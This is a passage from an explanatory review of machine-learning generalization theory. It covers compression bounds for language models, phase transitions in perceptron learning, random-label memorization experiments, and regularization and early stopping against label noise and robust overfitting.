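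For networks, Wilson favours a prior that halves with every extra bit needed to describe the hypothesis. The penalty then depends on the compressed size of the trained model, regardless of how many other functions the network could have represented. Wilson calls this a soft preference for simple solutions. His example is a polynomial of degree 150 that penalises terms more heavily the higher their power of x. It fits simple data with its low-order terms but can still fit pure noise exactly.

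Wilson uses this bound to address two apparent puzzles. In benign overfitting, a model that can fit noise perfectly still predicts well on structured data. The bound allows for this because the solution for structured data compresses well. In double descent, test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow. Wilson argues that beyond the point of perfect fit, larger models reach similar training error with solutions that compress better, so the bound falls again as well. Such bounds can also be respectably low. Wilson cites a guarantee of at most 16.6% error, with 95% confidence, for a model with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes.

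Wilson is right that a huge hypothesis class doesn't by itself imply overfitting. But this doesn't overturn the 2019 result, which also covers existing PAC-Bayes bounds and bounds that give each hypothesis its own value. In the linear example, the stored noise makes the solution hard to compress. Deleting the noise weights would give a small bound, but for a different classifier. The open question is how closely real networks resemble their compressed versions. Wilson says that compressed models often perform nearly as well as the originals. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) objects that a guarantee for a version of the language model LLaMA2 with 2-bit weights need not hold for the original model.

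Wilson's bound doesn't support the smoothness claim either. The prior in the bound doesn't have to match the penalty used in training, so λ affects the bound only through the solution that training finds. If that solution switches at some λ from memorizing the data to ignoring the input, its training error and compressed size can both jump, and so can the bound.

### Do the newest bounds for language models involve λ?

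Several recent bounds for language models are non-vacuous, meaning that they guarantee something better than random guessing. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) derives one that depends mainly on the number of parameters per training token times the number of bits per parameter. The paper holds parameters per token at about 1/20 as models grow, so the bound applies when data and model grow together, and its main term is smooth in their ratio. In the paper's worked example, with 3 bits per parameter, the guaranteed loss is about 1.8 nats per token above a training loss of about 2, while random guessing would give a loss of about 11.

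The formula doesn't contain λ, so weight decay could affect it only through measured quantities, such as the training loss and the loss added by rounding the weights. And 1.8 nats is almost 70 times the 0.0264-nat improvement from the best weight decay schedule in the Muon experiments, so a jump large enough to ruin a tuning run would easily fit under this bound. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026), which measures complexity by the features active inside a model, leaves even more room. Its bound for the small language model GPT-2 is 14.8 bits, against a measured loss of 7.4 and a random-guessing baseline of 15.6.

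Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) give a tighter bound in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding. They then trained a second copy to imitate the fine-tuned model while adjusting very few parameters, and rounded each of these to one of five values. The guaranteed accuracy on new tasks was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy, and 9 to 51 points above the model's accuracy before fine-tuning.

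Their bound depends only on the measured accuracy, the compressed size of the update and the amount of data, so two updates that match on all three get the same guarantee, whatever λ produced them. The bound does restrict jumps indirectly, because changing λ is unlikely to open a gap of much more than 11 points as long as the update stays that small. But this limit comes from adjusting so few numbers, not from λ. When Zhu and colleagues adjusted many more numbers in the same model, using a standard low-rank update, the bound was vacuous.

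## How can test error jump when data and model size grow together?

In the thermodynamic limit, the number of training examples n and the number of weights N go to infinity together, with the load α = n/N held fixed. Test error can then be studied at different values of α, such as two examples per weight. The term comes from physics. A block of ice melts at a sharp temperature only because it contains an enormous number of molecules, while a cluster of a few dozen would melt gradually. A jump in test error is likewise perfectly sharp only in this limit.

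### Counting the weight settings that still fit

Most of this theory uses two networks of the same design, a teacher and a student. The teacher has random weights and labels random inputs. The student's weights must be chosen to reproduce those labels. The teacher's own weights would do so perfectly, so zero training error is always possible. When the student has zero training error, the generalization gap equals the test error ε, the probability that the student and teacher label a new input differently.

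Haussler, Kearns and colleagues (1996), in *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics*, turned an argument from physics into a theorem about such students. Sort all possible weight settings by their test error, and suppose that about exp(N s(ε)) of them have error ε. A setting with error ε agrees with the teacher on one random example with probability 1 − ε, and on all αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN). Multiplying the two gives the average number of settings that still fit the data:

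survivors at error ε ≈ exp(N[s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε)])

For large N, the sign of the bracket determines whether any settings survive. With N = 1,000, about 22,000 settings survive on average if the bracket is 0.01, but only 0.00005 if it is −0.01. Physicists call s(ε) the entropy and −α ln(1 − ε) the energy, and describe learning as a competition between them. At any error ε where the energy is larger than the entropy, the data eliminate every setting with that error.

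The largest ε at which the two curves meet is an upper bound on the student's test error. Haussler and colleagues proved that, in the thermodynamic limit, this bound holds with probability approaching 1 for any training method that fits all the data. Unlike the finite-class bound, it depends on how many settings have each level of error.

More data makes the energy curve steeper, which moves the last crossing toward smaller errors. If the entropy curve has a hump, the crossing moves gradually along the hump's far side until the energy curve rises above the whole hump. The crossing then jumps to the next hump, or to zero if there is none. With two humps of suitable heights, the bound jumps twice.

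### Two one-layer classifiers

A perceptron is a one-layer classifier that outputs the sign of w·x, the weighted sum of its inputs. If the inputs are equally likely to point in any direction, two perceptrons disagree on a fraction of them equal to the angle between their weight vectors divided by π. Martin and Mahoney explain why test error can jump using two versions of this classifier that differ only in which weights they allow.

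In the first, the weights can take any real values. There are infinitely many settings, so one measures their volume instead of counting them. The volume at angle πε from the teacher is proportional to about sin(πε)^N, which gives s(ε) = ln sin(πε) up to a constant. A student picked at random from the survivors will almost certainly have the error at which s(ε) + α ln(1 − ε) is largest. Setting the derivative to zero gives

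π cot(πε) = α/(1 − ε)

For small ε the left side is about 1/ε, so ε ≈ 1/α. The equation has a solution at every α, and the solution changes smoothly with α. ε never reaches zero, because some weight vectors very close to the teacher's always fit the data too.

In the second version, every weight is either −1 or +1. A student that differs from the teacher in j of the N weights satisfies cos(πε) = 1 − 2j/N, or equivalently j/N = sin²(πε/2). The number of ways to choose those j weights is about exp(N H(j/N)), where H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the binary entropy. Therefore

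s(ε) = H(sin²(πε/2))

This curve starts at zero when ε = 0, is almost flat at first and peaks at ln 2 when ε = 0.5. The energy curve also starts at zero, but with slope α, so it is always higher near the teacher. With 1,000 weights, the networks closest to the teacher differ from it in one weight and already have a test error of 2%. There are only 1,000 of these networks, and each has a probability of about 6 in 10¹⁴ of fitting 1,500 random examples.

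The rival settings that survive longest are much farther away, where there are vastly more settings. At α = 1.4, the two curves still cross at ε = 0.32. At α = 1.448, they just touch at ε = 0.25, and for any larger α they meet only at ε = 0. The bound on test error therefore drops from about 0.25 to 0 as α passes 1.448.

The table compares this bound with the finite-class bound, which is ln 2/α, or about 0.69/α, for N weights of ±1. The column for continuous weights gives the approximate error of a typical student, not a bound.

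| α | Continuous weights, typical error | ±1 weights, entropy bound | ±1 weights, finite-class bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 1.2 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1.4 | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.31 | 0 | 0.46 |
| 2.0 | 0.27 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 5.0 | 0.16 | 0 | 0.14 |

At α = 1.5 the finite-class bound still allows an error of 0.46, although the student has almost certainly found the teacher exactly. With 1,000 weights, the incorrect students closest to the teacher have an error of 2%, so the finite-class bound must fall below 2% to guarantee an exact match. That takes about 34,000 examples, while the entropy bound needs about 1,450. Haussler and colleagues point out that the number of examples grows as N^(3/2) for the finite-class bound but only as N for the entropy bound, where N is the number of weights.

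### From an estimate to a proof

The counting argument shows that the jump comes no later than α = 1.448. The expected number of rivals that fit the data grows exponentially with N up to this threshold and shrinks toward zero beyond it. In *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, Lyuu and Rivin (1992) calculated the threshold as 1.44797 for inputs that are themselves strings of ±1. This improved on *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons* (Baum and Lyuu, 1991), which had proved that perfect generalization occurs by α = 2.0821.

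The expected number of rivals can stay high even when a typical training set leaves none, because a few unusual training sets leave huge numbers of them. Physicists estimate the typical number with the replica method, which swaps the order of two limits without a general justification. Györgyi used this method in 1990 to find that the ±1 perceptron jumps to perfect generalization. Haussler and colleagues give the threshold from such calculations as α = 1.245, and report that exhaustive computer searches with up to 32 weights were consistent with it. So for α between 1.245 and 1.448, the teacher is typically the only setting that fits, even though the average number of rivals is still enormous.

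In the same year, Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung found in *Learning from examples in large neural networks* (1990) that error eventually falls as the inverse of the number of examples when weights are continuous, but can jump when weights are discrete. Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby generalized this result in *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples* (1992). In smooth networks, whose weights and activation functions are both continuous, error eventually follows an inverse power law. In other networks, generalization can jump from poor to perfect if the student can represent the teacher's rule. They also compared simple averages like the ones above with the replica method and found that the averages are a very good approximation for one-layer students that can represent the rule.

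The full proof came in 2017, when Barbier, Krzakala and colleagues showed in *Optimal Errors and Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* that the replica formulas are correct for a broad class of one-layer models with random inputs. They evaluated their formula numerically and found the ±1 perceptron's jump at an α of about 1.249. They identify it with the transition physicists had predicted, so the difference from 1.245 is presumably numerical. For a perceptron whose weights are a mixture of zeros and normally distributed values, the same formula gives an error that falls smoothly as α increases.

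The result from Barbier and colleagues concerns the best possible student, which knows how the teacher's weights were drawn and averages over all weight settings in proportion to their probability given the data. They note that such a student is built not to overfit, so badly chosen regularization does not cause the jump. Below the threshold, the data contain too little information to identify the teacher, and no penalty or stopping time can supply it.

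Above the threshold, a student may still fail to find the teacher. Barbier and colleagues analysed an efficient algorithm called generalized approximate message passing, which repeatedly updates an estimate of each weight and its uncertainty. It reaches perfect generalization only above α = 1.493. Between 1.249 and 1.493, the data determine the answer, but the researchers knew of no efficient algorithm that finds it and tend to think none exists. *Learning by Steering the Neural Dynamics* (2025) lists four algorithms that can solve the problem at least outside a window from about 1.0 to 1.5. So in practice, test error would probably reach zero near α = 1.5 instead of 1.25.

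The calculations from 1990 suggest that test error can jump because training can get stuck in a poorer solution. For intermediate amounts of data, this metastable state exists alongside the solution that generalizes perfectly, and training can leave it only by crossing a barrier of higher loss. Two models trained on the same data can therefore end up with very different test errors, depending on their initial weights.

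### Networks with hidden layers

The earliest results on networks with a hidden layer suggest that test error can jump even when weights aren't restricted to ±1. In a committee machine, K hidden units each output −1 or +1, and the network outputs the majority value. *Discontinuous Generalization in Large Committee Machines* (Schwarze and Hertz, 1993) uses the replica method to study fully connected committees with many hidden units. When the number of examples is proportional to the number of inputs, test error levels off above zero. When the number of examples is proportional to the much larger number of weights, test error drops discontinuously, with continuous weights as well as binary ones. Physicists call this kind of change specialization, because the hidden units start to learn different features.

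A parity machine has the same kind of hidden units but outputs their product, so flipping any unit flips the output. According to *Jamming in multilayer supervised learning models* (2018), a student with three or more hidden units can't generalize at all from a small amount of data. Its weights have no overlap with the teacher's until α reaches a threshold, where the overlap jumps to a positive value.

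A version of the counting argument shows why, for a machine with continuous weights whose hidden units each receive a separate block of inputs. Let R be the overlap between the weights of a student unit and the corresponding teacher unit, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. For small R, requiring this overlap lowers the entropy by about R²/2. Each student unit then matches its teacher unit slightly more often than chance, with a correlation of about 2R/π. The product of K units therefore has a correlation of (2R/π)^K with the teacher's output, and the gain in fitting the data is about α(2R/π)^K. With K = 2, the gain and the entropy loss are both proportional to R², so the gain is larger once α exceeds π²/8, or about 1.2, and the overlap can grow gradually from zero. With K = 3, the gain is proportional to R³, so for a slight overlap the entropy loss exceeds the gain at any α, and the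 student can improve only by jumping to a large overlap. In this approximation the jump comes near α = 2.7, where R goes from 0 to about 0.87 and test error falls from 0.50 to about 0.35.

These machines are still far from modern networks because their units output only −1 or +1. Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2025) removed that restriction in *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation*, which studies networks with one wide hidden layer and a broad choice of activation functions. The width is proportional to the number of inputs d, so the number of weights grows as d², and the number of examples grows at the same rate.

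With little data, the best student learns only certain combinations of the teacher's weights, and its error falls slowly. Beyond a threshold, its individual hidden units align with the teacher's and the error drops. For ReLU units, normally distributed weights and a hidden layer half as wide as the input dimension d, the predicted threshold is 5.54d² examples, or about 11 per weight. In the simulations d was 150, so the network had 11,250 trainable weights and the drop should come at about 125,000 examples. Random noise in the labels did not remove the transition. With a purely quadratic activation and normally distributed weights, the theory predicts no transition.

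Barbier and colleagues derived this with the replica method and an additional assumption they could not prove, but the simulations agreed closely with the predicted errors. The simulations also showed that the better solution is hard to find. At the settings just described, a sampling method reached it only when started near the teacher's weights. In other cases, both this method and Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks, got close from a random start, but the time they needed seemed to grow exponentially with d. If this holds generally, a practitioner with enough data for the jump might never see it, and test error would continue along the slower curve.

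*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up from the same group, covers networks with several hidden layers. It predicts one transition per layer, beginning with the layer nearest the input and moving deeper as the data increase. Deeper teachers are harder to learn. Within a layer, some units specialize before others, which could split one large drop in test error into many smaller ones. Whether training reaches the best solution depends on the teacher, particularly on whether its output weights are discrete.

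Barbier and colleagues argue that this regime is relevant to current practice, because developers making the best use of a fixed amount of computation increase a language model's parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. This is a good reason to study the thermodynamic limit, but weaker evidence that language models have such jumps, since the theory describes fully connected networks that learn from random teachers and does not describe the course of training.

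### How far the argument reaches

After reviewing the committee machine, the parity machine and a one-layer classifier with an unusual activation function, Martin and Mahoney concluded that "nearly any non-trivial model exhibits this behavior" in the thermodynamic limit. The claim is too strong unless models with smooth learning curves count as trivial. Perceptrons with continuous weights have no jump, and neither do the wide quadratic networks with normally distributed weights.

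Even for a single class of models, whether test error jumps can depend on the rule to be learned. Haussler and colleagues consider rules of the form "answer yes if all the inputs in this list are 1", where each of N inputs is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Suppose the true rule is to always answer yes. Each example then rules out every list containing an input that was 0, which removes about half of the remaining candidate inputs. With a million inputs, about 20 examples suffice, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. The worst rule that still fits the examples has an error near 1 well before that point and 0 soon after it. The natural load here is n/log₂N instead of n/N, and the jump comes when it reaches 1. If the true rule is to always answer no, with the same model and inputs, the bound on test error instead falls gradually, roughly as (ln α)/α.

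Noise can also smooth the curve. Haussler and colleagues studied a variant of the ±1 perceptron in which the student could not match the teacher exactly, so even the best student made some errors. Once this unavoidable error exceeded about 1.2%, their bound no longer jumped. With noise added to the inputs, the jump disappeared at about 2%. These figures describe an upper bound, so the true curve might keep its jump at higher noise levels, as the noisy ReLU networks suggest. Still, real datasets often contain a few percent of wrong labels, so a jump that depends on perfectly clean data would rarely matter in practice.

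Finite size rounds the jump as well. For a ±1 perceptron with 1,000 weights, the average number of rivals that fit the data is about two million at α = 1.4 and less than one in a million at α = 1.5. With 20 weights, it is 24 at α = 1, about 1 at α = 1.45 and 0.08 at α = 2, so the change is gradual. Modern networks have far more than 1,000 weights, so size alone would not blur a jump much. The other assumptions are harder to meet. Real images and text are not random inputs, no teacher network generates their labels, and few trained networks have weights limited to two values. (Weights stored with 16 bits are discrete too, but neighbouring values are so close together that the continuous case is probably the better guide.)

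These jumps all occur as the amount of data changes, which is their most important limitation as evidence about regularization. They show that the gap between training and test error can be discontinuous in α, which the classical bounds do not reveal. The smoothness claim, however, is about varying the regularization parameter λ with the data held fixed. The jumps can make this claim false only if their position depends on λ, because changing λ can then move a jump past a fixed α.

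For one such parameter, this does happen. The temperature τ is the amount of randomness in training. *Phase Transitions of Neural Networks*, a review from 1997, describes the ±1 perceptron when training is very noisy. A setting with error ε makes about αNε mistakes on the training data, and training reaches it with a probability proportional to exp(−αNε/τ). The quantity that decides the outcome is then

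s(ε) − αε/τ

which is zero for a copy of the teacher. A rival wins as long as s(ε)/ε is larger than α/τ. The largest value of s(ε)/ε is about 1.70, at ε = 0.30. With α = 170, raising τ past 100 therefore makes test error jump from 0 to about 0.30, once training has run long enough to settle.

This discontinuity occurs as the person training the model varies a parameter they control, but the gap between training and test error doesn't jump. At such high temperatures the data are so plentiful that the two errors are almost equal, so the student goes abruptly from perfect learning to underfitting while the gap stays close to zero. Seung and colleagues found that when the student can't represent the teacher's rule exactly, test error need not rise steadily with the temperature τ, so some randomness in training can help. Martin and Mahoney model deep learning with two parameters, a load and a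 temperature, and assume that real networks have boundaries of this kind. Only experiments on trained networks can test that assumption.

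## Can regularization stop a network from memorizing random labels?

The experiments that prompted Martin and Mahoney's paper trained ordinary image classifiers on random labels. A network can fit such labels only by memorizing them, so its training accuracy shows how much memorization a regularizer still allows.

### Training on random labels

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) used two standard image collections, CIFAR-10 (50,000 training images in ten classes) and ImageNet (about 1.28 million in 1,000 classes). They trained some networks on the true labels and others on labels drawn uniformly at random, without retuning any settings for the random labels. Nothing a network learns from random labels helps on new images, so its test accuracy should be about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 0.1% on ImageNet.

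On CIFAR-10 they compared five networks with 1.2 to 1.7 million weights each. The Inception and AlexNet designs are small versions of those convolutional networks, and the other designs are fully connected, with hidden layers of 512 units. The regularizers were weight decay and random cropping, a form of data augmentation. The table gives accuracies in percent, and a dash marks a combination they did not report.

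| Network | Test, cropping and weight decay | Test, cropping only | Test, weight decay only | Test, neither | Random labels, training | Random labels, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 89.05 | 89.31 | 86.03 | 85.75 | 100.0 | 9.78 |
| Inception without batch normalization | – | – | 83.00 | 82.00 | 100.0 | 10.12 |
| AlexNet | 81.22 | 79.66 | 77.36 | 76.07 | 99.82 | 9.86 |
| Three hidden layers | – | – | 53.35 | 52.39 | 100.0 | 10.48 |
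| One hidden layer | – | – | 50.39 | 50.51 | 99.34 | 10.61 |

With true labels, training accuracy was at least 99.8% in every case, so the generalization gap was practically equal to the test error. For Inception, the gap was 11 points with both regularizers and 14 with neither. With random labels and no regularizers, the gap was about 90 points for every network. According to *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, memorizing the random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as training on the true labels.

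On ImageNet they trained a larger network, Inception V3, and also tested dropout. The last column is training accuracy minus test accuracy, in percentage points.

| Labels | Augmentation | Dropout | Weight decay | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | yes | yes | yes | 92.18 | 77.84 | 14.3 |
| True | yes | no | no | 92.33 | 72.95 | 19.4 |
| True | no | no | yes | 90.60 | 67.18 | 23.4 |
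| True | no | no | no | 99.53 | 59.80 | 39.7 |
| Random | no | yes | yes | 91.18 | 0.09 | 91.1 |
| Random | no | no | yes | 87.81 | 0.12 | 87.7 |
| Random | no | no | no | 95.20 | 0.11 | 95.1 |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularization is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". It is not necessary because networks without any regularizer still did far better than chance on true labels, and it is not sufficient because networks with weight decay and dropout still memorized about 90% of ImageNet's random labels.

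The first half of this conclusion is easy to overstate. On ImageNet with true labels, the three regularizers together cut the gap from 40 points to 14, a large effect on the quantity that Martin and Mahoney's hope is about. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues restated their findings in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2021). They still held that regularization techniques fail to explain why large networks generalize, but they now described their contribution as a way to test proposed measures of generalization, rather than as a way to define a network's effective capacity, as they had in 2016.

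### Partly random labels

Zhang and colleagues also replaced each CIFAR-10 label with a random one with probability p, varying p from 0 to 1. The networks fitted the training set perfectly in every case, so test error again equaled the generalization gap. It rose gradually with p, from its normal level to 90%, the error rate of random guessing. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a "steady deterioration" and report no jump.

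This is some evidence against the sharp threshold in label noise that Martin and Mahoney's two-parameter explanation of these results would predict. A curve drawn through a limited number of noise levels could still miss a sharp change, but memorization doesn't require one. For example, a classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image might be right 86% of the time when the labels are clean. With half the labels randomized, it would be right about 48% of the time (half of 86% plus half of 10%). Its accuracy would fall in a straight line as p increased, even though it memorizes every training label.

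The experiment also varied the data and not the regularizer, so it says little about the smoothness claim for λ.

### The usual settings, or any setting?

Zhang and colleagues tested whether regularizers at their usual settings stop a network from memorizing random labels. They switched each regularizer on or off but did not search for a strength that would prevent memorization. Their results therefore don't rule out such a strength, although Martin and Mahoney's summary, that regularization "fails to prevent this", can be read to mean that none exists.

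One of their own networks is a counterexample to the stronger reading. With weight decay on, AlexNet failed to converge on CIFAR-10's random labels, though it reached 100% training accuracy on the true labels with the same regularizer. Inception and the fully connected networks still fitted the random labels perfectly with weight decay. Martin and Mahoney found the random-label result "not so easy" to reproduce, which suggests that it depends on the training settings more than the word "easily" in the original paper implies.

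When labels are fully random, a regularizer can prevent overfitting only by preventing learning altogether, as *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains. Random labels force the test error to be high, so the gap between the two errors can be small only if the training error is also high. The best possible outcome is therefore no better than a null model. The earlier bound for large λ shows that a strong enough weight penalty can prevent learning in this way. A more useful question is whether a regularizer can stop the network from fitting noise while still letting it learn real patterns.

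### Tuned regularizers

Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017), in *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, trained a small AlexNet-style network on CIFAR-10 with true labels and, separately, with random labels. They varied the dropout rate from 0 to 0.9, weight decay from 0 to 1, and the amount of random noise added to the inputs or hidden layers. They also combined dropout with adversarial training, in which the network trains on images altered to mislead it. For each regularizer, they plotted validation accuracy on real data against training accuracy on random labels.

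With some regularizers, the network memorized fewer random labels but did about as well on real images. Dropout was the most effective, especially when combined with adversarial training.

This is good evidence that tuned regularization can hinder memorization selectively. But Arpit and colleagues mostly describe it as slowing memorization, so a network that had fitted few random labels by the end of their runs might fit more with longer training. They also used a network similar to the one that Zhang and colleagues couldn't get to fit random labels with weight decay, and regularization may hinder memorization less in other designs. *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (2023) found that standard dropout still let a nine-layer convolutional network overfit when 10% of the labels were random. The paper's own method removed much of the memorization by reserving certain neurons for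 particular examples during training and switching those neurons off afterwards.

More recently, in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained networks on the usual labels but also assigned each training image a second, random label. An extra output layer predicted this random label from the network's internal representation of the image. It can do this accurately only if the representation identifies individual images, so its accuracy measures memorization. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, the accuracy was about 70%.

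They then added a penalty, with strength λ, for representations that allow such predictions. As λ increased, accuracy on random labels fell to chance. In a version with 10% wrong class labels, test accuracy was highest at λ = 10⁵. At this setting, the network fitted fewer of the wrong labels, while its training accuracy on the correct ones stayed high. Ordinary weight decay, when strong enough, drove the share of wrong labels that the network fitted close to 0%. Over the range of strengths they tried, it improved test accuracy about as much as the new penalty did.

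So some settings stop a large modern network from memorizing wrong labels. But Becker and colleagues also found that less memorization doesn't always mean less overfitting. On ImageNet without added noise, their penalty raised test accuracy by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and narrowed the gap between training and test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and only 50,000 training images, test accuracy fell even at small λ while training accuracy stayed the same, so stronger regularization widened the gap.

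They argue that a network must memorize some examples when a class has few of them, because the features those few share may be accidental. In a further test on a version of ImageNet with some rare classes, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images, which fits this explanation. Part of the CIFAR-100 result has a different cause. Some of the test images are near-copies of training images, so memorizing the training images helps on the test.

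When they applied the penalty only to the last of the transformer's 12 layers, it also moved some of the memorization to earlier layers, and random labels became easier to predict from layers 2 to 6. Applying the penalty to every layer prevented this shift but did not improve test accuracy.

### Why networks fit correct labels first

Early stopping can protect against wrong labels because networks usually fit the correct ones first. If 40% of 1,000 cat images are given a wrong label chosen at random from nine other classes, 600 images keep the label "cat" and each other label gets about 44. Similar images push shared weights in similar directions, so the 600 correct labels dominate early in training. Fitting a wrong label takes longer because the network has to learn something specific to one image.

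In a linear model, the order can be calculated. Start from zero weights and run gradient descent with learning rate η on half the squared error. After t steps, the model has fitted a share

1 − (1 − ηd²)ᵗ

of the labels' component along a direction with singular value d. For η = 0.01 and the three directions used earlier for ridge regression (d² = 100, 1 and 0.01), the shares after 100 steps are 1.00, 0.63 and 0.01. Ridge regression with λ = 1 gives 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01, so stopping at step t works much like a penalty of strength 1/(ηt). Patterns that many examples share tend to lie along directions with large d. Random labels spread over all directions, including the many with small d that gradient descent reaches last.

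Deep networks behave similarly in experiments. When Arpit and colleagues randomized 20% to 80% of the labels, validation accuracy peaked before training accuracy became high, then declined as the network fitted the noise. The number of images close to a boundary between predicted classes rose sharply as the network began fitting the noise, so fitting it required a more complicated function.

Li, Soltanolkotabi and Oymak (2019), in *Gradient Descent with Early Stopping is Provably Robust to Label Noise*, proved this for overparameterized networks, under assumptions about the structure of the data. Even if a constant fraction of the labels is wrong, the first iterations of gradient descent fit essentially only the correct ones. Fitting the wrong labels requires moving the weights far from their starting values, which takes many more iterations.

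The advantage of correct labels depends on the kind of noise. If the 400 mislabelled cats all get the label "dog", correct labels outnumber the most common wrong label by only 600 to 400 instead of 600 to 44, and the network can learn the error as a pattern. *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks* (Baygorrea and Gomes, 2026) tested a rule that chooses the stopping point from the network's predictions alone, using small networks trained on handwritten digits. With wrong labels spread evenly over the other classes, the rule did about as well as established ones when up to 40% of labels were wrong, but much worse at 60% or more. It also did worse than established rules when each wrong label was the next class in order. Early stopping can therefore help only if there is a good time to stop and the person training the network can find it.

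### Penalties with guarantees

If fitting noise requires the weights to move far from their starting values, a penalty on that distance should keep the network from fitting noise, even without early stopping. Hu, Li and Yu (2019), in *Simple and Effective Regularization Methods for Training on Noisily Labeled Data*, proved that such a penalty works for sufficiently wide networks. Their bound on the error on new, correctly labelled data doesn't depend on the network's size and is comparable to the bound achievable without label noise.

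They proved the same for a second method, which adds a trainable number bᵢ to the network's output for each training example i. Training then fits f(xᵢ) + λbᵢ, rather than f(xᵢ) alone, to the given label yᵢ. If the label is wrong, bᵢ can absorb the error. The user discards all the bᵢ after training.

A linear model shows why this is a form of regularization. Starting from zero, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit exactly. Here that means the smallest ‖w‖² + Σbᵢ² with bᵢ = (yᵢ − f(xᵢ))/λ. Substituting for bᵢ and multiplying by λ² gives

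Σ(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))² + λ²‖w‖²

which is ridge regression with strength λ². Very wide networks stay close to their starting weights during training and behave almost like linear models in the change of those weights, which is how Hu and colleagues could prove guarantees. For the same reason, their proof may not cover networks whose features change substantially during training.

Other methods try to preserve what the network learned early on. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (2020) keeps a running average tᵢ of the network's past predictions for each example and adds the term

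(λ/n) Σ log(1 − pᵢ·tᵢ)

to the training loss, where pᵢ is the current prediction. The term is lowest when the two agree. As *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021) explains, this keeps examples with correct labels influential and stops those with wrong labels from taking over later in training. The penalty is essential. When the researchers only used the running averages as training targets, without the extra term, the targets themselves eventually overfitted the wrong labels.

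### Is early stopping the only remedy?

The tables in Zhang and colleagues' paper don't support Martin and Mahoney's view that only early stopping has a substantial effect. On ImageNet with true labels and no other regularizer, stopping at the best moment would have raised test accuracy from 59.8% to 63.2%, while data augmentation alone raised it to 73.0%. With weight decay, early stopping would have added about five points. The early-stopping figures are optimistic because the researchers used the test data to pick the best moment. On CIFAR-10, they saw no potential benefit from early stopping.

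The best case for early stopping comes from adversarial training. This procedure searches for the small change to each image that raises the loss most, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed image. Robust error is the error rate on images changed by such attacks. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that robust test error on CIFAR-10 fell to 43.2% shortly after a scheduled cut in the learning rate at epoch 100, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, even as robust training error kept falling. On ImageNet, robust test error rose from 62.7% to 85.5% under one type of attack and from 63.0% to 94.8% under another.

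Oddly, error on unaltered CIFAR-10 images fell slightly over the same period, from 13.9% to 13.4%. So whether a network is overfitting can depend on which error one measures.

They then tried other remedies on CIFAR-10 with a smaller network, tuning the strength of each. Cutout hides part of each image, and mixup trains on blends of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method adds 500,000 images labelled by another classifier. The table shows robust test error in percent.

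| Remedy | End of training | Best point during training |
|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on held-back data | 46.9 | 46.7 |
| Penalty on absolute weights | 53.0 | 48.6 |
| Penalty on squared weights | 55.2 | 46.4 |
| Cutout | 48.8 | 46.7 |
| Mixup | 49.1 | 46.3 |
| Semi-supervised training | 47.1 | 40.2 |

No other remedy had a lower error at the end of training than early stopping, although the semi-supervised method's error was within its own random variation of early stopping's. Adding a penalty, cutout or mixup to early stopping hardly helped (right-hand column). Only adding the extra images made a larger difference, reducing the error to 40.2%.

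Rice and colleagues report that the weight penalties could remove the overfitting completely, but only by "drastically over-regularizing the model". A penalty strong enough to prevent overfitting therefore exists, but it is of little use.

Smoother learning-rate schedules did not prevent the overfitting. They made the error change more smoothly during training, but the lowest error was higher than with the abrupt cut in learning rate. An abrupt change in test error can therefore come from the schedule and be worth keeping.

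*Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) still describes conventional regularization and augmentation as no better than early stopping for this problem. But researchers have since developed more specialized remedies, such as training against small harmful changes to the weights, averaging weights over time, and giving some examples more influence than others. The claim that only early stopping works is therefore out of date, even for adversarial training.

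A related failure, *catastrophic overfitting*, remains harder to control. In fast adversarial training, which uses a one-step attack to save compute, the network can suddenly lose nearly all its robustness to stronger attacks. Rice and colleagues treat this as a separate phenomenon because a stronger attack reveals it even on the training data. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026), a penalty on squared weights did not prevent it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that the failure has reappeared in a new form after each fix. In its experiments, constantly pulling the weights toward their running average ruined training at moderate strength, so its method resets the weights only when a test shows that robustness is failing.

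### What this means for the existence claim

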